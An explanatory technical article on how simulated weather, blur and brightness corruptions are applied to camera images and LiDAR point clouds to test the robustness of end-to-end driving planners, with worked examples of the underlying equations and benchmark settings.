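# How Fog, Snow, Rain, Blur and Brightness Changes in Camera and LiDAR Data Degrade End-to-End Driving Planners

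## End-to-end driving planners and sensor corruption

An end-to-end driving planner is a neural network that turns a car's sensor data into the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. An early example, ALVINN (1988), used a simple neural network to turn camera and laser range finder signals into steering commands (Chen, Wu et al., *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, 2023). Today's planners are much larger and usually output a trajectory, a sequence of future positions that a separate controller converts into steering and braking.

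Most planners use cameras, and some add LiDAR, a laser scanner that times reflected light pulses to produce a set of 3D points called a point cloud. Bad weather degrades the data from both sensors. Fog, for example, reduces contrast in camera images and scatters laser light before the pulse reaches the car ahead. To study the effect on driving, researchers take sensor recordings from ordinary trips, add simulated fog, snow, rain, motion blur or brightness changes, known as corruptions, and measure how much worse the planned path becomes.

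### One frame, from sensors to path

*DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner of the same name that uses both cameras and LiDAR. For each frame, the software crops and shrinks the pictures from three forward-facing cameras and joins them into one image 1,024 pixels wide and 256 high. It also turns the LiDAR points into an image by sorting them into a grid seen from above, which extends 32 metres to the front, back, left and right of the car (*Supplementary Material for DiffusionDrive*, 2025). Layers of a neural network then convert both images into features, which are arrays of numbers with no preset meaning. Training shapes these features to carry the information that later stages need, such as the fact that a car-sized object is ten metres ahead and slightly to the left.

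The network places the features on a bird's-eye-view map of the ground. The last stage, the planning decoder, uses this map to produce eight points (x, y), half a second apart, covering the next four seconds. Other planners use a shorter horizon. *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes two seconds of images from six cameras, uses no LiDAR, and plans three seconds ahead.

A planner can also receive two inputs that don't come from a camera or LiDAR. These are a route command, such as "turn left", and the ego state, which is the measured speed, acceleration and recent motion of the ego vehicle (the car the planner drives). Fog changes neither input. On a straight road, a planner with a clean ego state can often produce a passable path without any images, which makes almost every robustness result harder to interpret.

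How much the planned path depends on the image varies with the planner's design. Liao and colleagues tested a version of their decoder that received only a compressed summary of the scene, and it scored 55.1 out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark. The score rose to 87.1 when they gave the decoder direct access to the bird's-eye features at the points along each candidate path. Local detail in these features matters to this planner, so corruption that degrades the detail can directly affect the planned path.

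### How this differs from a modular system

When Hu, Yang and colleagues wrote *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), most industrial systems ran a separate model for each task. In these modular systems, perception finds the surrounding objects and draws a 3D box around each. Prediction estimates where the boxes will go, and planning picks a path between them. The planning module receives only the boxes and predicted tracks, not the images. Jiang and colleagues point out that the planning stage therefore cannot detect or correct perception mistakes.

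If fog makes a cyclist so faint that the detector's confidence falls just below its threshold, a modular planner receives an object list without the cyclist. An end-to-end planner passes features from stage to stage, so a weak trace of the cyclist may reach the planning decoder, and training can in principle teach the network to slow down for such traces. This is a reason to expect robustness, but only experiments can show whether it holds. Modular planners are still easier to debug, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because engineers can inspect the list and see that the cyclist is missing.

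A driving system is end-to-end if training couples all its parts to the final driving behaviour, so it need not be a black box. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current systems keep maps, object representations and other intermediate structure.

### Multi-task, diffusion and language-model planners

Hu and colleagues' UniAD is the standard example of a multi-task network. It tracks other road users, maps lanes, forecasts everyone's motion, predicts which areas will be occupied and plans a path. Its modules communicate through queries, which are learned vectors that each gather information about one thing, such as a particular car or a lane divider. The planner combines the query for the ego vehicle with the route command, compares the result with the bird's-eye features and outputs waypoints. An optimiser then shifts those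 waypoints away from areas that the occupancy module predicts others will occupy. A corrupted image can therefore harm the plan through both the features used to produce the initial waypoints and the occupancy map used to correct them.

VAD has a similar layout but represents the scene with vectors. Lines represent lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings, and arrows represent the motion of other road users. Training penalizes planned paths that come too close to another road user or a road boundary, or that point against the lane direction. On the road, nothing checks the path after the network produces it.

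DiffusionDrive deals with a different problem, namely that a driver often has several good options. A network that outputs a single path may end up averaging between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right. Liao and colleagues start from 20 anchors, typical paths that they obtain by clustering the human trajectories in the training data. To each anchor *a* the planner adds a little random noise *ε*:

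τ = √ᾱ · a + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here τ is the noisy path, and ᾱ sets the mix of anchor and noise. An ordinary diffusion model begins from pure noise, where ᾱ is close to zero. DiffusionDrive stops the noising after 50 of 1,000 steps, so τ stays near its anchor. Guided by the scene features, the decoder then removes noise from all the paths in two rounds and gives each a confidence score. The planner selects the path with the highest score. In fog, the network may distort a path or score the wrong one highest. A successor, *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025), adds reinforcement learning because imitation alone leaves many of the alternative paths poor.

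Vision-language-action models (VLAs) start from a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) builds on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters. It takes the ego state, a written instruction and four successive frames from each of three cameras, and outputs a sequence of action tokens that decode into a trajectory. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 2,048 and represents a small movement and change of heading. The model outputs actions directly in simple situations but first writes out a chain of reasoning about the scene in harder ones. Its broad prior knowledge is meant to help in rare conditions, presumably including bad weather, but misreading one object early in the reasoning might also distort everything that follows.

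### What counts as a corruption

A simulated corruption changes the sensor data but not the recorded scene, so every car and lane marking stays where it was. This makes the test inexpensive and controlled, because each scene has a clean and a corrupted version, and the human driver's recorded path serves as the reference for both. That reference is flawed, however, because the human drove in clear air and would probably have driven more slowly in real fog.

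Adversarial attacks also alter the input, but unlike snow, they are tailored to a particular network. An attacker searches for the change that does the most damage, sometimes one too small for a person to notice. Xie, Kong and colleagues, in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), describe attacks as the worst case and natural corruptions as the average case. A planner may cope well with snow and still fail against a sticker designed to fool it, so the two kinds of robustness need separate tests.

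Complete sensor failure removes the data. Xie and colleagues simulate a dead camera by setting every pixel to zero. For LiDAR, they keep the points in a 90-degree sector ahead of the car, because models trained on both sensors did so badly with no LiDAR at all. Failure and corruption overlap in practice, since their benchmark counts the loss of some cameras or frames among its ordinary corruptions.

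Unfamiliar traffic is a separate problem from sensor corruption. An ambulance coming the wrong way down a street can cause a planner to fail even when its images are perfectly sharp. Real storms tend to combine the two problems, with spray on the lens and other drivers behaving oddly, but a corruption test isolates only the effect of degraded sensor data.

### From classifying images to planning paths

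The method comes from image classification. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which applies simulated damage, such as blur and compression artefacts, at graded strengths to photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set. The drop in a classifier's accuracy measures its fragility. Because the damage is simulated, researchers could test every model on the same images without waiting for bad weather.

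Driving researchers applied the same method to 3D perception. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, designed 27 corruptions for cameras and LiDAR, most of them at five strengths across three driving datasets. They sorted them into weather, sensor faults, motion, distorted objects and misalignment between sensors. Detectors that did well on clean data also tended to do well on corrupted data, and motion effects lowered performance most. Xie and colleagues' RoboBEV tested 33 perception models on eight camera corruptions at three strengths. Models that did better on clean data again tended to do better on corrupted data, but they did not necessarily lose a smaller share of their score. Both teams named their corrupted version of the nuScenes dataset "nuScenes-C", but the two datasets are different. Another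 benchmark, Robo3D, simulated corruptions of LiDAR data.

Tests of planners followed from 2024. One is RoboDriveBench, which Liao, Qi and colleagues present in *RoboDriveVLM* (2025). It applies fog, snow, rain, motion blur and brightness changes to nuScenes images and point clouds, and darkness only to the images. It then scores the planned trajectory, whereas the earlier benchmarks scored bounding boxes. For planners that take text, it also corrupts the prompt. A full run covers about 64,500 trajectory predictions.

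Testing planners directly was necessary because perception scores do not measure how sensor corruption affects the planned path. A missed object matters to planning only if detecting it would have changed the path. In the same snowfall, one detector might miss three cars parked on the far side of the road, while another misses only the car braking directly ahead. Mean average precision, the usual detection metric, combines precision and recall over all the labelled objects of each class, so it would very likely favour the second detector, even though its error is the one likely to cause a crash. Guan and colleagues describe detection metrics as only weakly related to planning.

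A corruption can also spoil a plan while leaving every object detected, for instance by shifting the estimated distance of the car in front by a metre. Some planners produce no bounding boxes to score. AutoVLA, for example, outputs actions, with or without a written explanation. Perception tests are still useful for diagnosis. If a trajectory goes wrong in fog, they can help determine whether the network missed a pedestrian or detected one but planned badly.

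### Open-loop and closed-loop test beds

A planner test can reveal different things depending on whether the plan affects what happens next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop testing. In open-loop testing, the planner receives recorded sensor data and proposes a trajectory, which the evaluator scores against what the human did or against the recorded surroundings. The next frame comes from the human's drive, whatever the planner proposed. In closed-loop testing, the car follows the plan, in a simulator or on a road, so its next sensor data depend on where it ended up.

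Three test beds recur in corruption research, and they differ mainly in whether a planner's error affects its later inputs. If fog shifts a plan 30 centimetres to the left, an open-loop test records the error and starts again from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the car moves to the shifted position and the next foggy image comes from there, so the error may shrink or grow.

**nuScenes** is a dataset of 1,000 real driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, recorded with a LiDAR scanner and six cameras covering 360 degrees. Planning tests on it are open-loop and usually report how far the planned path is from the human driver's and how often it overlaps with other road users over three seconds. The dataset's weakness is that the driving varies little. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang et al., 2024) reports that the car only needs to continue straight in around 75% of the validation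 frames.

**NAVSIM** also uses real recordings, from eight cameras and five LiDAR sensors, but leaves out trivial scenes such as standing still or driving at constant speed. It simulates the planner's four-second trajectory while, in the first version, other road users repeat their recorded motion without reacting. The PDMS score combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort. Liao and colleagues call these metrics closed-loop in DiffusionDrive, whereas Cao and colleagues class the first version as open-loop. Open-loop is more accurate because the planner never receives a new image after its plan begins. The second version, by Cao and colleagues, makes other vehicles react and adds a stage with synthetic images rendered from positions near where the first plan might have led.

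**Bench2Drive** is a closed-loop benchmark that runs in the CARLA driving simulator. The planner must complete 220 routes of about 150 metres each, five for each of 44 situations such as a sudden cut-in or a blocked lane. The weather varies across the routes and in the official training data, which covers 23 weather settings, including fog and rain. A planner has therefore usually trained on the kind of poor visibility it meets on these routes, unless the experimenter further corrupts the rendered images.

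## Simulating fog, snow, rain, blur and brightness in camera images

Researchers add weather to a recorded image in one of two ways. They can overlay a pattern, such as white specks for snow, and blend it with the pixels underneath. Or they can calculate how the weather would have changed the light travelling from each object to the camera, which requires the distance to everything in view. A single camera doesn't measure that distance. Most corruption benchmarks use overlays, which require only the image.

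Much of the layer code comes from ImageNet-C, including a fog effect that was written for 224-pixel-wide photographs of animals and objects and is now used to test driving planners. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which measured how much corrupted images hurt object detectors, came with imagecorruptions, an installable package of such functions. The open-source image library imgaug wraps that package and produces identical outputs. Liao and colleagues used imgaug for four of the six camera corruptions in RoboDriveBench.

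The layers are crude, but they do hide information that people use. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of questions about driving images under 15 corruptions. When people answered some of the questions, their score for judging the car's steering and speed fell from 69.5 out of 100 on clean images to 54.1 on corrupted ones.

In the examples below, brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and contrast means the difference between two brightnesses.

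### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light out of the straight path between a car and the camera, so less of the car's own light arrives. They also scatter daylight into that path, which adds a grey glow known as airlight. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, simulate both effects with a standard equation in HIDE, their benchmark for vision-language-action planners:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−β·d)

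J is an object's brightness in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that remains after d metres. β sets the density of the fog. At β = 0.06 per metre, each metre removes about 6% of the remaining light, so the light decreases exponentially with distance.

Suppose a dark car of brightness 0.1 is on a road of brightness 0.4, both 30 metres away, in fog with β = 0.06 and A = 0.8. The transmission t is exp(−1.8), or about 0.17. The car brightens to 0.68 and the road to 0.73, so their contrast falls from 0.30 to about 0.05. Airlight adds the same amount to both, so the difference between them is the original contrast multiplied by t. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, the contrast falls from 77 levels to 13. At 5 metres the contrast would be 0.22, and at 60 metres it would be 0.008, or about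 two grey levels.

DriveBench uses a layer instead. The code generates fractal noise, a cloud-like pattern with large soft patches and smaller ones inside them, and blends it over the whole image. The ImageNet-C version of this recipe is

I = (J + c·N) · m / (m + c)

where N is the noise at that pixel, between 0 and 1, c is the thickness of the fog, and m is the brightest value in the original image. The last factor squeezes the sum back into the normal range. If m is 1 and c is 3, the factor is a quarter, and the contrast between the car and the road drops from 0.30 to 0.075. Xie and colleagues list thicknesses of 2, 2.5 and 3 for the three fog levels in RoboBEV, along with a second parameter for the smoothness of the noise.

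This formula doesn't include distance, so a car 5 metres away loses as much contrast as one at 100 metres. Real fog would leave the near car fairly clear and hide the distant one. The layer therefore makes nearby hazards too hard to see and leaves distant lane markings visible when real fog would hide them. The patches add another error. With c = 3, a noise difference of 0.1 between the car and the road behind it shifts their contrast by 0.075, which is enough to cancel or double it. Whether the planner can detect the car then depends partly on where a random patch falls.

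RoboDriveBench also adds a plain grey layer to its fog, with an opacity of up to 50%. At 50%, this layer halves every contrast in the image, again regardless of distance.

#### When the distance is unknown

The scattering equation needs a value of d for every pixel. Researchers can estimate one with a depth network, or project LiDAR points into the image and fill the gaps between them. Guo and Song take a cheaper route and guess the distance from the image row. On a flat road, a point lower in the image is closer to the car. For a camera at height h with a focal length of f pixels, a road point v rows below the horizon is at distance

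d = f·h / v

With f = 1,250 pixels, close to the value for the front camera in nuScenes, and h = 1.5 metres, a point 188 rows below the horizon is 10 metres away and one 62 rows below is 30 metres away. The formula gives no meaningful distance above the horizon, where Guo and Song cap the distance.

The guess works for the road surface but not for anything standing on it. If a truck is 15 metres ahead, a point on its tailgate 1.2 metres above the road appears 25 rows below the horizon, where the formula gives a distance of 75 metres. The correct transmission at β = 0.06 is 0.41, but the guess gives 0.01 unless the cap applies first. The simulated fog would hide the tailgate but leave the bottom of the wheels visible. It would also hide a pedestrian's upper body. Since half of HIDE's hazards are within 18.8 metres, its fog probably hides road users more thoroughly than real fog of the same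 density would.

Even with perfect distances, the equation simplifies real fog by assuming that it has the same density and brightness everywhere and by leaving out the halos around headlights. The equation also describes physical light, but image files store brightness on a curve that gives dark tones more precision, so applying it directly to stored pixel values distorts the result somewhat. Dehazing software that solves the same equation for J may therefore work better on simulated fog than on real fog.

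### Snow

ImageNet-C simulates snow from random noise. The code draws a number for each pixel from a normal distribution and enlarges the pattern so that single pixels grow into flakes. It sets values below a threshold to zero, which leaves isolated specks on a black background. It then blurs the specks along a slanted line to suggest falling, whitens the scene slightly and adds the specks on top. Values above the maximum of 1 become white.

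At RoboBEV's easy snow level, the random numbers have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and about 9% of them exceed the threshold of 0.5. The moderate level raises the mean to 0.2, which increases the share to 16%. The hard level raises the mean to 0.55 but also raises the threshold to 0.9, so the share falls to 12%. Hard snow therefore starts with fewer specks than moderate snow, but they are larger and brighter, and the blur spreads each one further.

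At the easy level, the whitening step in the ImageNet-C code mixes 80% of the original image with 20% of a brightened copy, in which each pixel is 1.5 times its grey value plus 0.5. The dark car from the fog example rises from 0.10 to 0.21 and the road from 0.40 to 0.54, so the contrast between them increases slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33. Real snowfall instead lowers contrast with distance, much as fog does. Almost all the difficulty in this recipe comes from the specks. Dong and colleagues add some of the missing contrast loss in their detection benchmark by putting a 30% grey layer over their snow and rain images and dimming them by 30%.

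### Rain

A raindrop moves while the shutter is open, so a camera records it as a streak. A drop 2 millimetres wide falls at roughly 6.5 metres per second and covers 6.5 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. At 2 metres from the 1,250-pixel camera, it leaves a streak about 40 pixels long and just over one pixel wide. At 20 metres, the streak is only 4 pixels long and an eighth of a pixel wide, too thin to see, but thousands of distant drops merge into a faint haze.

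A reasonable rain simulation therefore needs both streaks and a veil. In HIDE, Guo and Song combine motion-blurred streaks with a mild veil. DriveBench draws line patterns and blurs them, with no mention of a veil. RoboDriveBench uses RainLayer, an imgaug function that scatters drops over a coarse grid, enlarges them and blurs them into streaks. RainLayer's density setting is the probability that a drop starts in a given grid cell.

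How the rain looks depends on the size, speed and angle of the drops as well as their density, but Liao and colleagues list only the density. The imgaug documentation recommends its rain effect for images of around 192 by 256 pixels and suggests larger drops for larger images. A nuScenes image is 1,600 pixels wide, so two laboratories could both use a density of 0.20 and get visibly different rain.

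The road also stays dry in all these simulations. Real rain makes it reflective, and the reflections can hide lane markings or look like extra headlights. Other vehicles also throw up spray. For a planner that follows lane markings, a wet road may well be a bigger problem than the rain streaks.

### Brightness and darkness

The simplest way to brighten an image is to multiply every pixel by the same number and clip anything above 1. With a multiplier of 1.5, a lane marking of brightness 0.7 on a road of 0.4 becomes 1.0 on 0.6, so it stands out more. But a white van of 0.8 in front of a sky of 0.95 disappears, because both become 1.0. With a multiplier of 2.5, the road also reaches 1.0 and the lane marking disappears too. After clipping, no later processing can tell which white pixels belonged to the van.

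ImageNet-C adds a constant to the brightness instead of multiplying it. RoboBEV also adds 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 to the brightness in HSV, a colour format that stores brightness separately from hue and saturation. Adding 0.5 raises every pixel that started at 0.5 or above to maximum brightness but leaves differences among the darker pixels unchanged, so the dark car on the grey road keeps its contrast of 0.30. Corruptions with the same name can therefore remove quite different information from an image.

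HIDE has two brightness effects based on driving situations. One imitates leaving a tunnel, when the camera is still set for the dark. It multiplies brightness by 1 + 4s/5, where s is a severity from 1 to 5, up to a fivefold increase. The brightening is strongest in the upper centre of the image, where the tunnel opening would be, and a curve compresses the highlights before they reach white. The other effect is glare from a single light source. Guo and Song draw a small bright core with a wide bloom around it, raise the black level of the whole frame, and add faint ghost reflections on a line through the image centre. They also vary the position of the glare, which a whole-image brightness change can't do.

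Darkening an image by multiplication loses much less information than brightening it does. RoboBEV multiplies brightness by 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3. At 0.3, the image still has about 77 of its 256 grey levels. Some neighbouring shades merge (levels 10 and 11 both become 3), but a network could undo most of the change by scaling the image back up.

Real darkness is harder to undo because noise is larger relative to the signal when there is less light. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies by about the square root of the average. With 10,000 photons the variation is 100, or 1%, and with 100 photons it is 10, or 10%. A pedestrian who is 5% darker than the background is therefore easy to distinguish at 10,000 photons but hidden by noise at 100, at least within a single pixel. DriveBench simulates this effect by darkening the image along a curve, then adding Poisson noise for the random arrival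 of photons and Gaussian noise for the sensor's electronics. A darkened daytime image still differs from a real night image, however, because the cars' headlights are off.

### Motion blur

While the shutter is open, a moving camera spreads the light from each point over several pixels. To simulate this, the code replaces each pixel with the average of the L pixels along a short line:

B(x) = (1/L) · [J(x) + J(x + u) + … + J(x + (L − 1)u)]

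Here u is a step of one pixel in the direction of motion. This operation is called convolution, and the set of weights along the line is the kernel. Some versions give the pixels unequal weights, so the streak fades towards one end.

Blur affects small objects most. If a dark pole is 3 pixels wide and its contrast with the background is 0.30, a sideways blur of 15 pixels reduces the contrast to 3/15 of its original value, or 0.06. The same blur only softens the edges of a car 200 pixels wide. Xie and colleagues found in RoboBEV that motion blur barely changed the overall distribution of pixel values but still caused a marked drop in performance, so a check of brightness statistics alone would miss it.

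For a turning car, the length of the blur follows from the geometry of the camera:

L ≈ f·ω·T

where f is the focal length in pixels, ω is the turn rate in radians per second and T is the exposure time in seconds. A car in a tight corner might turn at 30 degrees per second, or 0.52 radians per second. With f = 1,250 pixels and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the blur is about 6.5 pixels long. At dusk, a 30-millisecond exposure would stretch it to 20 pixels. On a gentle bend taken at 5 degrees per second in daylight, it would be about one pixel. Doubling the focal length doubles each of these figures. Distance has no effect, since rotation shifts near and far points by the same angle, so here a flat recipe is physically correct.

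RoboBEV's motion blur has a radius of 15 or 20 pixels, with a spread that grows from 5 to 15 pixels. How severe this blur is depends on the size of the image. A 15-pixel smear covers 7% of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph but less than 1% of the width of a nuScenes image. Planners also often shrink the image, and reducing it to a quarter of its width would shrink the 6.5-pixel blur from the tight corner to less than 2 pixels.

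#### Zoom blur

When the car drives straight ahead, points in the image move outwards from the spot it is heading for, and nearby points move faster. During an exposure of T seconds, a point r pixels from that spot and d metres ahead shifts by about r·v·T/d pixels, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At 15 metres per second with a 10-millisecond exposure, a kerb 10 metres ahead and 400 pixels from that spot smears over about 6 pixels. An object in the same part of the image but 50 metres ahead smears over about 1.2 pixels.

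Zoom blur approximates this by averaging copies of the image enlarged by slightly different factors. A 2% enlargement shifts a point that is 400 pixels from the centre outward by 8 pixels and leaves the centre in place. The outward direction is correct, but the method ignores how far away objects are. It also keeps the middle of the image sharp, where the car in front usually is. A planner could therefore perform well under zoom blur but badly under line blur, which smears the car in front as much as everything else.

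DriveBench treats blur from front-to-back motion and blur from left-to-right motion as separate corruptions. The code for Dong and colleagues' benchmark, published under the name thu-ml, also has a separate function for each. RoboDriveBench has a single corruption called "motion", with a strength given as a zoom factor of 2, 4 or 6. These factors are unlikely to be literal enlargements, because doubling the image would smear a point 400 pixels from the centre across another 400 pixels. They can't be imgaug's standard severity numbers either, since those stop at 5. RoboDriveBench most likely tests some form of zoom blur, so its motion results are of little use for judging the effect of blur in sharp turns.

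### RoboDriveBench's camera settings

Each camera corruption in RoboDriveBench comes at three strengths. Besides imgaug, Liao and colleagues use Automold, a library of effects for road images.

| Corruption | Library | Setting | Easy | Mid | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | imgaug | Severity; grey layer | 1; 10% | 3; 30% | 5; 50% |
| Snow | imgaug | Severity | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Rain | imgaug (RainLayer) | Density | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
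| Brightness | Automold | Severity | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Darkness | Automold | Brightness value | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Motion | imgaug | Zoom factor | 2 | 4 | 6 |

In the darkness row, a higher "brightness value" means a harder test, so the number is presumably the share of brightness removed. The hard setting would then keep 20% of the original brightness and the easy setting 80%. In the brightness row, the severities of 1, 3 and 5 must stand for coefficients that Liao and colleagues don't list, because Automold's function takes a coefficient between 0 and 1. Anyone reproducing the benchmark would need its code to confirm what the values in both rows mean.

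The steps are also uneven, with rain density rising tenfold from easy to mid and then only doubling. The numbers in different rows have no common unit. Mid fog and mid snow are both set to 3 only because the library uses the same scale for both, and the shared number does not show how either compares with real weather.

### What the recipes leave out

A flat layer draws all the snow in front of every object. In a real snowstorm, only flakes between the camera and an object can cover it, so a car 5 metres ahead has far fewer flakes in front of it than a building 80 metres away. To reproduce this, the code would have to place flakes in three dimensions and hide those behind nearer objects, which again requires the distance at every pixel.

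Simulated weather can also be inconsistent from frame to frame, which matters because many planners, including AutoVLA, use several successive frames. If the code draws new random noise for every frame, patches of fog that should last for seconds appear and vanish within half a second. This could make the test too easy, because an object hidden in one frame may be clear in the next, or too hard, because flickering patches resemble motion. Imgaug's functions accept a fixed random seed, which repeats the same pattern in every frame, but then the fog stays in one place in the image while the road moves past it, like dirt on the lens.

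The same difficulty arises between cameras. Neighbouring cameras have slightly overlapping views, and independent noise can hide a cyclist in fog in one view but leave them clear in the other. A planner that combines six views might use the clear one, although real fog would affect both about equally.

Water on the lens stays in one place and can cover a road user for many consecutive frames. RoboDriveBench does not simulate this. DriveBench overlays transparent circular droplets and blurs the result, and it has a separate effect that blurs an elliptical part of the image to imitate an obstruction. HIDE places a blurred, darkened disc over 8% of the image at its lowest severity and 60% at its highest. All of these are simpler than a real drop, which acts as a small lens and adds a distorted, often upside-down view of the scene to the image.

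Finally, the recipes start from an image whose exposure the camera has already set. In strong sunlight, a camera shortens its exposure within a fraction of a second, so images rarely stay evenly overexposed. For this reason, HIDE can restrict the overexposure of its tunnel exit to the latest frame. In the dark, the camera lengthens the exposure or amplifies the signal, which keeps the image brighter but adds motion blur or noise. Scaling the pixels reproduces neither response and can't recover detail lost in the original exposure. If the recorded sky was already pure white, darkening it produces a uniform grey, whereas a shorter exposure would have shown the clouds.

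## Simulating fog, snow, rain, glare and motion error in LiDAR point clouds

A LiDAR scanner fires each infrared pulse in a known direction. If the reflection arrives after a time τ, the object is at distance

R = c·τ / 2

where c is the speed of light. An object 30 metres away returns the pulse after 200 nanoseconds. The scanner places a point at that distance along the pulse's direction and records the strength of the return as the point's intensity. The scanner used for nuScenes has 32 lasers at different vertical angles on a spinning head, and one rotation yields tens of thousands of points.

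Even in clear air, little of a LiDAR pulse returns to the sensor. A surface such as a car door scatters the light in all directions, so the share that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance R. If we ignore constant factors, the receiver gets a power of ρ/R² from a surface with reflectivity ρ.

Fog, rain and snow disturb LiDAR measurements in two ways. The particles scatter or absorb part of each pulse on its way out and part of the reflection on its way back (attenuation), so distant points disappear when their returns drop below the weakest signal the scanner can detect. They also scatter some light straight back to the receiver before the object's reflection arrives (backscatter), which creates false points close to the scanner. Scanners often report only the strongest return for each pulse, so if a snowflake two metres away returns more light than the car behind it,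 the scanner records a point at the snowflake instead of on the car.

Unlike a camera pixel, every LiDAR point includes its distance from the scanner, so researchers can calculate, for each point recorded in clear air, what the scanner would have measured in bad weather.

### Fog

RoboDriveBench uses the fog simulation from *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021). For each recorded point, the code calculates the return from the object and the return from the fog, and keeps the stronger one.

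The object's return is a weakened copy of the original. For a point at distance R₀ with intensity i, it is

i_object = i · exp(−2αR₀)

The attenuation coefficient α corresponds to the fog density β in the camera equation. The factor of 2 is there because the pulse crosses the fog twice, whereas light reaching a camera crosses it once.

The fog's return is harder to calculate because fog fills the whole path and sends back light from every distance along it. Nearby fog contributes most, except in the first metre or so, where the beam hasn't yet entered the receiver's field of view because the laser and receiver sit side by side. The combined return therefore rises to a peak close to the scanner. No simple formula gives the height of this peak, so the code calculates the return numerically every 10 centimetres and takes the largest value.

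If the object's return is stronger, the point keeps its position but its intensity drops. If the fog's return is stronger, the code moves the point along its beam to the distance where the fog's return peaks, then multiplies that distance by a random factor between a half and two. Without the random factor, all the false points would lie on a circle around the car. In one example from Hahner and colleagues, the fog is thick enough to hide an object 30 metres away.

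The method reproduces a pattern seen in real fog. On a road with a hill on one side and open space on the other, false points appeared only on the open side, because the hill was close enough to give a stronger return than the fog.

The code estimates the laser's power from each point's recorded intensity and assumes the same reflectivity for every object. The simulated returns from the object and the fog therefore both scale with the recorded intensity, which cancels out when the code compares them. For a given α, the same distance threshold determines which points stay and which move for both a black car and a reflective road sign, although in real fog the black car would disappear first.

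The code also never adds or deletes a point. A pulse aimed at open sky returns nothing in clear air, so the recording has no point to move, although real fog produces many false points in those directions. Every distant point that disappears becomes a false point near the car, while a real scanner would lose some of them altogether. The simulation is still useful, since detectors trained on it did slightly better in real dense fog.

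#### From α to visibility

Meteorologists describe fog by its meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance at which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. This is roughly how far a person can see. Setting exp(−α·MOR) equal to 0.05 gives

MOR = ln(20) / α ≈ 3 / α

The table applies this formula to RoboDriveBench's three fog levels. The last three columns give exp(−2αR), the fraction of an object's clear-air return that remains after the light travels through the fog to the object and back.

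| Level | α (per metre) | MOR | Left at 10 m | Left at 30 m | Left at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.005 | 600 m | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| Mid | 0.02 | 150 m | 67% | 30% | 9% |
| Hard | 0.06 | 50 m | 30% | 2.7% | 0.07% |

In the hard fog, a car 30 metres away returns less than 3% of its usual LiDAR signal, whereas 17% of its light would reach a camera.

The table treats the three numbers as values of α, following Hahner and colleagues, who match them to optical ranges of about 600, 150 and 50 metres. Liao and colleagues describe them as the optical range itself, which can't be right. In metres, the longest range would be six centimetres, and in kilometres, the ranges would be 5, 20 and 60 metres, making the "easy" fog the thickest. The confusion probably began in the supplement to the 27-corruption detection benchmark, where Dong (2023) writes that α "can represent meteorological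 optical range".

### Rain and snow with LISA

Fog droplets are so small that only their combined effect matters, but a single raindrop can produce a return of its own. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, therefore average the attenuation over all the drops, then place the drops wider than 0.05 millimetres one by one at random positions in each beam.

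A LiDAR beam widens as it travels. With the spread that Kilic and colleagues assume, 0.003 radians, it is 9 centimetres wide at 30 metres and has passed through about 64 litres of air. In rain of 7.29 millimetres per hour, the usual formula for drop sizes puts roughly 165 of these drops in that space. A drop of diameter D at distance r returns

P_drop = ρ_drop · exp(−2αr) / r² · (D/w)²

where w is the width of the beam at that distance. The last factor is the share of the beam that the drop intercepts. Water reflects about 2% of the light that hits it head-on.

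A raindrop 2 millimetres wide intercepts a ninth of the beam at 2 metres from the scanner, where the beam is 6 millimetres wide. Ignoring attenuation, the drop returns about 0.00056 on the ρ/R² scale. A car with a reflectivity of 0.3 at 30 metres returns 0.00033, so the scanner records the drop instead. At 5 metres, the same drop would return only 0.000014, and the scanner would record the car. The drop's return falls with the fourth power of distance, so false points from rain cluster near the scanner.

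For each beam, the code picks the drop with the strongest return and compares it with the object. If both are too weak to detect, the code deletes the point. If the drop is stronger, the point moves to the drop's position. Otherwise the point stays, with a lower intensity and a small random error in its distance. The error grows as the signal weakens:

σ = ΔR / √(2·SNR)

Here ΔR is the scanner's range accuracy, which Kilic and colleagues set to 9 centimetres, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. σ is about 3 centimetres for the car in the example and about 6 centimetres for a point that the scanner can only just detect.

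The code generates new drops for every scan, which is realistic for LiDAR. At 15 metres per second, a car moves 75 centimetres between consecutive nuScenes scans, so each beam meets different drops.

Rain only slightly weakens the LiDAR return from an object. Kilic and colleagues check their attenuation against an empirical formula, α = 1.45·q^0.64, where q is the rain rate in millimetres per hour and α is in decibels per kilometre. At 7.29 millimetres per hour, RoboDriveBench's hard setting, the formula gives 5.2 decibels per kilometre, so an object at 30 metres loses about 7% of its return, compared with 26% in the benchmark's easy fog. Most of the damage from simulated rain must therefore come from false points, distance errors and deleted points.

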